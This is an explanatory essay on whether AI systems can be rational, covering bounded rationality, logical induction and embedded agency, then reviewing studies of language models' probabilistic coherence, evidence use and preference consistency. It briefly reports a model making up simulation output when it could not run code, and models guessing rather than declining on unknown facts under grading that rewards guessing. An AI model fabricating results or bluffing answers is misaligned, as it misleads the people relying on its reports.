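The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued that people can be rational without doing these calculations, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. A machine that skipped the calculations but still made the choices they recommend would not avoid the problem, according to van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. A problem is NP-hard because of the task of producing the right output for every input, so any process that did this quickly would be a fast method for solving the problem, whether it was conscious arithmetic or the activity of a neural network.

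Van Rooij and colleagues argue that people are very unlikely to have an evolved answer to look up for every situation, because the number of new situations they can face is unlimited. The same argument applies to a machine that did most of its computing during training.

Bales considers this argument in relation to AGI and gives two replies. First, a machine can use a less detailed picture of the world. If it ignores 10 of its 30 facts, it has only about a million states to consider, although it will make mistakes whenever the missing facts matter. Second, a machine could approximate the ideal, and expected utility theory would then still describe its behaviour fairly well.

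Approximating the right answer is often NP-hard too, which weakens the reply about approximation. One common task is to find the most probable explanation of some evidence. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that it can be just as hard to find an explanation that comes close to the best one, or even one guaranteed to have a probability above zero. Some problems have good, fast approximations, but someone has to show this for each problem.

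Their own solution is to restrict the range of situations. A bird can fly in ordinary weather even if no bird could cope with every storm. Similarly, a problem that is intractable in general may be easy for the inputs an agent normally meets. This fits Bales's expectation that machines will be coherent mostly in situations they meet often. It is the most defensible version of the "as if" view, but it limits what the theory can predict, because outside the normal range the machine's choices might look nothing like those of an ideal agent.

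### Settling for good enough

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. It means rationality judged given limited time, memory and computing power. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon had already proposed that people stop searching once they find an option that meets an "aspiration level". He later named this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

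Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, even though a higher price would be better. This can be rational if offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and waiting for another costs $1,000. A seller who accepts the first offer gets $16,000 on average. One who holds out for $18,000 waits for two further offers on average, which also leaves $16,000. One who accepts the first offer above $15,000 gets $17,000 and waits for half a further offer on average, which leaves $16,500, so satisficing is the best policy in this case.

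Satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough, can also save a lot of calculation. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, could go in about 10^24 ways. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible one, he had to examine fewer than 100 of them in each of two test positions. Satisficing also doesn't require complete preferences. A home buyer who cannot weigh a garden against a shorter commute can set a minimum standard for each.

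Deciding how high to set the aspiration level is difficult. In the house example, $15,000 works well only because of the offers and the cost of waiting. If waiting cost $100, the seller should hold out for $18,000. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research and found that satisficing is typically worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not. A machine that knows the probabilities and has time to use them would therefore usually have no good reason to satisfice.

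### The best program for a given machine

A more exact standard came from computer science in 1995. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that designers should look for the best program instead of the best action. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, which a real machine usually can't work out in time. A program that eventually finds the perfect chess move is no use if it takes 10^50 times too long and loses on the clock. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run would do better:

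*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run

V(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the average utility of the outcome when machine *M* runs program *l* in the set of environments *E*, weighted by how likely each environment is. V already includes any utility lost to slow thinking, because the world keeps changing while the program runs.

Machines can always meet this standard in principle. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs must have the best average result at chess under tournament rules.

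Russell and Subramanian illustrate the effect of time pressure with a letter-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives. In one of their numerical examples, one procedure takes five seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5 on average, while another takes seven seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after eight seconds, the machine should use the slower procedure. If instead the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slower procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The faster procedure has a 50% chance, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which makes it the better choice even though its answers are worse.

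Finding the best program is much harder than knowing that it exists. Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal programs for simple machines like the letter sorter, but not for chess. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can solve the problem completely.

Bounded optimality measures how well a machine uses its hardware, not how good its decisions are. A thermostat might run the best program its hardware allows, yet a supercomputer with a slightly flawed program could still make far better decisions. A machine could therefore make better decisions than any human while using its computing power less well than people use their brains.

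### When a shortcut is the best use of limited thought

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a way of explaining human thought as the best use of limited mental resources. For a single decision, the best shortcut, or heuristic, is:

*h*\* = argmax (expected utility of the result − expected cost of thinking), over all heuristics *h* that the brain can use

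A person who spends time and attention on a decision gives up whatever else they could have done with them. Suppose that comparing every insurance policy takes ten hours and finds one worth £300 to the buyer on average, while looking at only three takes one hour and finds one worth £250. If an hour is worth £10 to the buyer, the full comparison leaves them £200 better off (£300 − £100), and looking at three leaves them £240 better off (£250 − £10). A sensible buyer would look at only three, even though they would usually miss the best policy.

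This approach suggests that some apparent biases are sensible ways to use limited computing power. People often concentrate on the best and worst things that could happen, which can make them too afraid of flying or too fond of lotteries. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this may come from directing limited attention to the outcomes that matter most. The approach can also show when people gather too much information. In experiments where they judge whether more dots are moving left or right, they tend to gather more than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

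This does not mean that every human error is rational. When people's behaviour doesn't match the theory, researchers can revise their assumptions about how much mental effort a task takes. Without independent evidence of that effort, they could explain away almost any mistake. Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging people, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

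Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution and learning have usually found the best heuristic already, so people need not solve the equation in their heads. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* objects that this only moves the problem of intractability from the mind to evolution. For a machine, developers and the training process have to search for the heuristic, and they might find a good one but are not guaranteed to find the best.

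A machine may have no reason to use a shortcut that makes sense for a person. If a computer can compare every insurance policy in a second, the full comparison takes almost no effort and is worth nearly £300. Likewise, Lieder and Griffiths assume that people can count and remember but have no built-in operation for applying Bayes' theorem. A computer can apply it to a medical test result almost instantly, so limited computing power would hardly justify ignoring the base rate.

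### Uncertainty about mathematics

Limited thought also creates a kind of uncertainty that the standard theory does not allow. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't worked that out. We could find the digit just by thinking, whereas we would need an observation to learn how the coin landed.

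Probability theory requires an agent to be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that implies it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so every true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent agent must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

An agent without this certainty is open to a Dutch book. If its credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1, it will pay 10p for a ticket worth £1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit and knows that it isn't a 7 can sell the agent that ticket for a certain profit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, conclude that only an agent that knew every logical truth could avoid all such bets.

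Their alternative, logical induction, lets the agent lose some bets but not an unlimited amount of money. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical claim, equal to its credence in the claim. A share in a claim is worth $1 if true and nothing if false. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow theorem-proving program gradually settles which claims are true. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it. A strategy is efficiently computable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

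Suppose the agent prices every claim of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, for digits so far along that no efficient trader can predict them. A trader could sell the agent a share in one claim, wait for the theorem prover to settle it, then sell a share in another, and repeat this indefinitely. The trader would have to pay out $1 on about one share in ten, so it would gain about 40 cents per share on average. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price these claims at about 10 cents. The price of each claim must also converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

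Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, and that its credences approach full coherence as its running time increases without limit. A machine without unlimited knowledge of mathematics can therefore satisfy a precise standard for belief, though not perfect coherence. But the proof guarantees very little about how good the program's beliefs will be on any particular day. The program uses its resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to improve. It also does not decide what to think about or how to act. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

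### An agent inside the world it models

A real machine is a physical part of the world, made of chips and memory that obey the same laws as everything else. Textbook models instead treat the agent as separate from the world, receiving observations from it and sending back actions. The researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the problems this mismatch creates embedded agency. Simon made a similar point in 1955, writing that part of an organism's environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

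One problem is that a machine is too small to store a full set of credences about a world that includes itself. A machine with 30 bits of memory can be in about a billion memory states. A full set of credences would have to include one for each state, but the machine can store only 30 ones and zeros. Adding memory makes this worse, because each extra bit doubles the number of states. A machine therefore has to use a simplified model of itself. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI avoids the problem only because it is not part of the world. It considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of these environments contains it.

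Another problem is self-reference. Suppose an agent knows exactly what credence it gives the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 0.5." If its credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true, and the agent would raise its credence to 1. If its credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and the agent would lower its credence to 0, so no exact credence is stable. A logical inductor handles this by remaining slightly uncertain about its own credences, and its credences in a series of such sentences approach 0.5.

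The world may also contain other agents trying to predict this one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. FairBot reads the other program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will act. They can prove that *if* there is a proof that both cooperate, they will find it and cooperate. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, this guarantees that such a proof exists. When an agent cannot find a proof about another program, it still needs some degree of confidence about what the program will do, and Levine suggests logical induction as one way to supply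 it.

Finally, an embedded agent can modify itself. Das (2022), in *Rationality in current era*, describes research showing that self-modification does not harm perfectly rational agents but can make the performance of boundedly rational ones fall exponentially. A machine that chooses its actions imperfectly will also choose its modifications imperfectly, and those modifications will affect its later actions.

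### Never fully rational, but more rational than people?

The AI researcher Marwala (2018), in *The limit of artificial intelligence*, concluded that machines can never be fully rational but can be more rational than humans. The first claim is right for any complicated environment, although Marwala's reasons for it are weaker than the argument that perfect rationality is computationally intractable.

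Marwala argues that machines cannot be fully rational, partly because they never have complete information. But expected utility theory asks an agent to act on its own beliefs, so, as Russell and Subramanian note, even perfect rationality does not require knowing everything. Marwala also argues that all models of the world are wrong, and that a decision based on a wrong model "cannot possibly be rational". This confuses rationality with accuracy. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain and the real chance is 60%, taking an umbrella may be the best choice either way. Even a choice that turns out badly can be rational, such as drinking a glass of petrol that a barman served as gin and tonic, believing it to be one.

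Marwala's remaining reason is that most practical problems are non-convex. Someone who always walks uphill will reach the highest point in a landscape with only one hill. A non-convex problem can have many hills, and the walker might stop on a low one without knowing that a higher one exists. Marwala claims that one can never know whether one has found the best solution to such a problem. This is too strong, because the obstacle is the amount of computation, not non-convexity itself. If a problem has 30 switches, a computer can try all of the roughly one billion settings and be certain which is best, however many hills there are. With 90 switches, it cannot try them all, and there may be no shortcut.

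Das observes that Marwala attempts no rigorous proof that machines can be more rational than people. Marwala mainly argues that computers keep getting faster, which pushes back the limits on their rationality. But faster hardware does little for exact calculation. A computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only about ten more yes-or-no facts in the same time. Marwala also hopes that quantum computers will extend the limits, but as far as anyone knows, they could not solve NP-hard problems efficiently either.

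Still, a faster machine can improve its approximations, examine more options, and avoid shortcuts that save people effort. If it can run every program that a slower machine can run, and just as quickly, its best program must be at least as good as the slower machine's. A machine able to do everything a human brain does at the same speed could therefore be at least as rational as a person, and probably more so, since it would have other programs to choose from. But developers may not find the best program. The reasoning models in Kraishan's experiment did more computation than the models without reasoning, and were no less biased.

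## Do the beliefs of current AI systems fit together and follow the evidence?

No real machine can follow Bayes' rule exactly in a complicated world. Finding out how far current AI systems fall short, and whether people do any better, takes three kinds of test. Tests of coherence check whether a system's probabilities are consistent with one another. Tests of updating check whether those probabilities change by the right amount when evidence arrives. The third kind checks whether the system declines to answer when it doesn't know. A system can pass one kind and fail another, for example by giving coherent probabilities that ignore the evidence.

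The results so far are mixed. GPT-5 was far more coherent than people who answered the same questions, and several reasoning models weigh evidence at least as well as people. But models often give inconsistent probabilities in separate conversations, and some leading models guess at half or more of the facts they don't know.

### How bets measure incoherence

Suppose someone states probabilities for a finite list of events, and we know how the events are logically related. These probabilities are coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability. In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that they are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees the person a loss.

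If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated prices has an average profit of zero under it. Bets that made money in every outcome would have an average profit above zero, so there can be no such bets. If no such distribution exists, a winning set of bets can be found geometrically. The coherent lists of probabilities form a solid shape with flat sides, and a flat surface can separate any list outside that shape from it. The angle of the surface gives the stakes of the winning bets.

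The size of the best Dutch book also measures how incoherent the probabilities are:

L(*p*) = max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes ω of Σ *b*ᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The stake *b*ᵢ is negative for a bet against the event. The bettor chooses stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible, and L(*p*) is the resulting profit per dollar staked. L(*p*) also equals both the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent and Andrews's training penalty for incoherent beliefs. If the stated probabilities are 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, L(*p*) is 0.05, and lowering each probability by 0.05 would make them coherent.

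### Forecasts that guarantee a profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this measure to 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date), they showed the models the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability that the return would fall within each single range, each pair of ranges and each set of three, which makes 14 questions. They asked each question in a separate session. Across all the variations they tried, they collected 365,100 answers.

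In one unusually incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833. At these odds, a bettor could buy a $1 ticket on the fall and another on the rise for about 78.3 cents in total, and sell a $1 ticket on a small change for about 81.7 cents. If the stock moves a little, the bettor wins $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If it moves a lot, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents for each of the three $1 tickets.

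On these questions, the models ranged from nearly consistent to very inconsistent. The average guaranteed profit per dollar was lowest for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, at $0.002, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at $0.199. For comparison, a forecaster who gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.502 would lose $0.002 per dollar, and one who gave both a probability of 0.7 would lose $0.20.

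The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, which may partly explain this narrow range. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

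### Why the answers don't add up

Random variation explains little of the incoherence in the answers of GPT-OSS-120B, the model Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely. When they asked each question five times, the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. The incoherence almost disappeared when they asked all 14 questions at once, so the model could evidently make its answers consistent when it saw the related questions together. It became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, because the answers had more ways to conflict.

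Irrelevant remarks made the forecasts less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence. Among the most harmful was a note from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such a note could pull a probability of 0.3 up to 0.4 but leave the opposite event at 0.7, so that the two add up to 1.1. Relevant information could also reduce coherence, as it did when the model was given a news headline about the company.

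*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar difference between asking related questions in separate chats and asking them in one. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B 30 sets of related questions about future events. They tested whether the answers followed three rules: the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1, a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. In separate chats, the models broke most of these rules more than half the time. In a single chat, Gemini's answers allowed a Dutch book in only three of the 30 sets, and Gemma's in one.

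### GPT-5 compared with people

Unlike those studies, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared the model with a matched group of people who had answered the same questions. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, other researchers had asked Americans to make 78 judgements about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win. Imannezhad and colleagues took the answers of 553 participants and ran GPT-5 once for each of them. They told it the participant's age, gender, education and home state, and asked it to give first impressions as if the election had not yet happened.

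| Test | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when the chances of Trump and Biden winning one state should add up to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error when the chances of all four results in two states should add up to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" judged more likely than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The human errors were large, averaging 1.25. Two states have four possible results: Trump wins both, Biden wins both, or each wins one, which can happen in two ways. The probabilities of these results should add up to 1, but an average error of 1.25 means that many people's added up to more than 2. In more than a third of their errors about "A and B", people judged the combination more likely than *either* event alone, which GPT-5 almost never did.

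GPT-5 had the advantage of seeing its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so its answer about Trump in Ohio was always visible when it reached Biden in Ohio. People also answered these questions close together, so comparing them with GPT-5 is reasonable, but the error of 0.00004 is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do in separate conversations. The model had also learned the election result in training. To check whether this mattered, Imannezhad and colleagues ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates, and GPT-5 made even fewer errors about "and" and "or".

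GPT-5 was much more coherent than these people, but nearly one in five of its judgements about combined events still broke an elementary rule of probability.

### Coherent and wrong

Coherent forecasts can be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No one can make a Dutch book against these forecasts, but anyone can make money by betting against them.

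However, coherence has some connection with accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score whatever happens. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain add up to 1.1, and lowering each by 0.05 makes them coherent. The total squared error then falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it stays dry. As in this example, the improvement can be tiny compared with the remaining error.

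A system can also become coherent by giving uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that searched for Dutch books. In half of the runs, the models ended up doing this, and Dragonevskiy had to add a term that rewarded accurate confidence.

### Reading evidence and gathering it

In a test of belief updating, the researchers know what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three light up red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

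Each button starts with a probability of 0.25. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises the probability that A is biased to:

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.375

If A had shown green instead, its probability would have fallen to about 0.06. The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most likely to be biased, and name the most likely one at the end. Even a perfect player wins only 67.8% of games, because the evidence is sometimes misleading or too scarce.

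The 46 people who finished the experiment won about 61% of their games, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. But the people and the model differed in a way their win rates don't show. For each player, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence that player had gathered. If that figure was 64%, for example, the player lost about 4 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons, and any further loss came from misreading the results.

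Several models with extended reasoning interpreted the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. Across the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced the losses from misreading evidence by an average of 10.9 points, but reduced the losses from choosing evidence poorly by only 3.0. A model might therefore be better than a person at judging evidence that has already been gathered, but worse at deciding what to look into next.

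*From Prompts to Posteriors* also tests models on this kind of task, but without a human comparison group. In its main test, ProteinWorld, a model has to identify a protein from the results of up to six experiments. The proteins and experiments are fictional, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. The model receives a starting probability for each of eight types of protein and an exact description of how each type behaves. Without written reasoning, models' final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian investigator's. With reasoning, recent Gemma and Qwen models came very close to the exact probabilities, and their remaining mistakes were mostly in arithmetic.

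A harder version has no exact formula, so it has to be solved by computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes made up the output. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal investigator. Its performance depended on access to a tool, so a fair comparison would give people a computer too.

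### Bayesian hypocrisy

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested whether models accept their own way of reasoning when others use it. Using two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they repeated experiments that Cao and colleagues had published in 2019.

In one experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate what each participant should have concluded. Suppose the woman performed surgery, and a participant started with a 30% chance that she was the doctor and thinks that 50% of female doctors and 5% of female nurses perform surgery.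 The new probability that she is the doctor should be (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 81%.

The comparison used answers from 294 people and 420 responses from each model. Both the people and the models gave answers close to those implied by their own estimates. However, in at least 99% of their responses, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, which implies that the person who operated is certainly the doctor. Claude gave this a probability of 100% every time when it estimated the shares first, but typically 95% when it estimated them afterwards. Question order also affected people's answers, but less.

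In another experiment, people and models first made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about "Person X", who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this opinion from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were between 3 and 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1, even though all of them had just used the sex ratio of a profession in their own estimates. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models show the same hypocrisy as people, but to a greater degree.

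The accusation applies more to the people than to the models. In the hospital experiment, both models had answered that nurses never perform surgery. If so, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are certainly both doctors. Person X is then wrong, and a low rating for accuracy is consistent with the models' stated beliefs. Most people accepted that some nurses perform surgery, so for them the sex ratio should still have mattered a little.

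Pilot experiments with other jobs provide better evidence against the models. Someone who carves a pig or puts out a fire need not be a butcher or a firefighter, so the sex ratio remains relevant. Both models still condemned Person X strongly, while people judged Person X less harshly than they had in the doctor case. The models were probably reacting more to the appearance of sexism than to the quality of the inference.

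### Knowing when not to answer

A rational agent should also recognise when it has too little evidence to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and the current version has 3,000. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model does not get right. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%.

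Among leading models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48%. This large difference suggests that a model's general ability does not determine how often it guesses. The rate can also change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest effort setting, with no loss of accuracy.

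A model can have a low rate even if it can answer few questions correctly. A model that answered no questions would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that could hardly have answered most of the questions correctly. The rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy, on which the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 67%.

A high rate is not clear proof of overconfidence either, because guessing can be the best policy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right and scores zero if it declines to answer. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one has no penalty, guessing earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.8 points on average. Artificial Analysis notes that grading without a penalty gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question. A model trained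 under such grading might guess even when its own probability of being right is low. Testing for overconfidence would require asking the model for that probability and comparing it with how often the model is right.

People also bluff, and Artificial Analysis has no results from a matched group of people for this test, so its figures don't show whether GPT-6 Astra guesses more than a person would under the same rules.

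### Are the stated probabilities beliefs?

Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not reflect its beliefs in any meaningful sense. One reason for doubt is that different ways of obtaining a probability from the same model give different results.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two ways of getting probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode turned off. They gave the model 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked whether each label applied and whether it did *not* apply. They took one set of probabilities from those the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and got the other by asking the model to write down a probability.

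The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The model's next-word probabilities added up to about 0.74 on average, and the probabilities it wrote out added up to about 1.05. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the next-word probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. The same model can therefore seem too reluctant to accept claims, or slightly too willing, depending on the method. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the measurement method, not only from the model's underlying judgement.

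Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason to expect such shifts. Language models first learn to predict text, and the people who write it disagree. Suppose the training data comes from two people who write equally often, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first writes 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. If the predictor traded bets at those probabilities, a bettor could pay it 20 cents in a casual context for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, then sell the ticket back for 80 cents in a formal context. The bettor would gain 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

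More data would not remove the difference, because a document's style is evidence about who wrote it, and the predictor is right to use it when predicting text. But a user's choice of formal or casual language is no evidence about whether the claim is true, so a number that depends on that choice looks more like a prediction about authors than a belief about the world. Chatbots are trained further after this stage, which could reduce the problem, so the proof does not show how large the problem is in practice. Dragonevskiy tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found Dutch books worth up to 15 cents per dollar, using questions that differed in format or negation.

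A model whose answers change with the wording of a question may still have beliefs. People's answers change with the wording too, but we attribute beliefs to people because their answers are fairly stable and help to explain what they do. Some models meet this standard within a single conversation. Gemma and Gemini each gave mostly consistent answers, and when Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred one Gemma version's internal estimates to another, the second version's recommendations changed accordingly. There is much less evidence that a model keeps one set of beliefs across conversations.

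## Do the choices of current AI systems reveal stable goals?

Current AI systems often choose consistently enough that a single ranking of outcomes predicts most of their choices. But a system can rank outcomes without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highly. In the most direct test so far, seven language models wrote no better when the outcome at stake was one they had ranked near the top than when it was one they had ranked near the bottom. Models' rankings also seem less stable than early studies suggested, because some rankings change when the same options appear in a different order.

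### From choices to a utility function

To estimate a model's utility function, researchers ask it to choose between two outcomes, repeat this for many pairs, and look for numbers that explain the answers. Models don't always answer the same question the same way, so the numbers have to explain how *often* a model chooses each option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treat the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is:

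P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%.

Suppose a model chooses between a horse, a kayak and $10, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, so the square root in the formula is 1. The model takes the horse over the kayak 69% of the time, and the kayak over the $10 84% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, we can give the $10 a utility of 0, the kayak 1 and the horse 1.5. The formula then predicts that the model will take the horse over the $10 93% of the time, since Φ(1.5) is 0.93. If it does, one scale explains all three choices. If it usually takes the $10 instead, its choices form a cycle, and no utilities can explain them.

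With hundreds of outcomes, researchers fit the utilities to some of the pairs and check how well they predict the rest.

### An easy test in 2023

In an earlier study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 shopping choices like those behind Andrews's penalty for inconsistent preferences. GPT-3.5 had to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The goods were two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The usual consistency index is 1 minus Andrews's penalty, so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 for each of the four pairs of goods. It scored higher than human participants from a representative American sample.

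However, the test was fairly easy, partly because it used only two goods. With three or more goods, every pair of a shopper's choices can be consistent while a longer series of choices forms a cycle. This cannot happen with two goods, so there are fewer ways to fail. A shopper could also get a perfect score by following a very simple rule, such as always spending everything on the cheaper good. Andrews points out that the test also used fairly few budgets, and that researchers can easily give a language model a harder test.

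GPT-3.5's consistency also fell significantly when Chen and colleagues gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The options were the same, so a shopper with stable preferences would have chosen the same goods.

### Larger models, more consistent choices

Mazeika and colleagues used a much wider range of choices. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented the pairs in both orders and combined the answers.

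The larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random within each pair. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the expected utility of their possible results. This held even when a model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with the outcome "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028".

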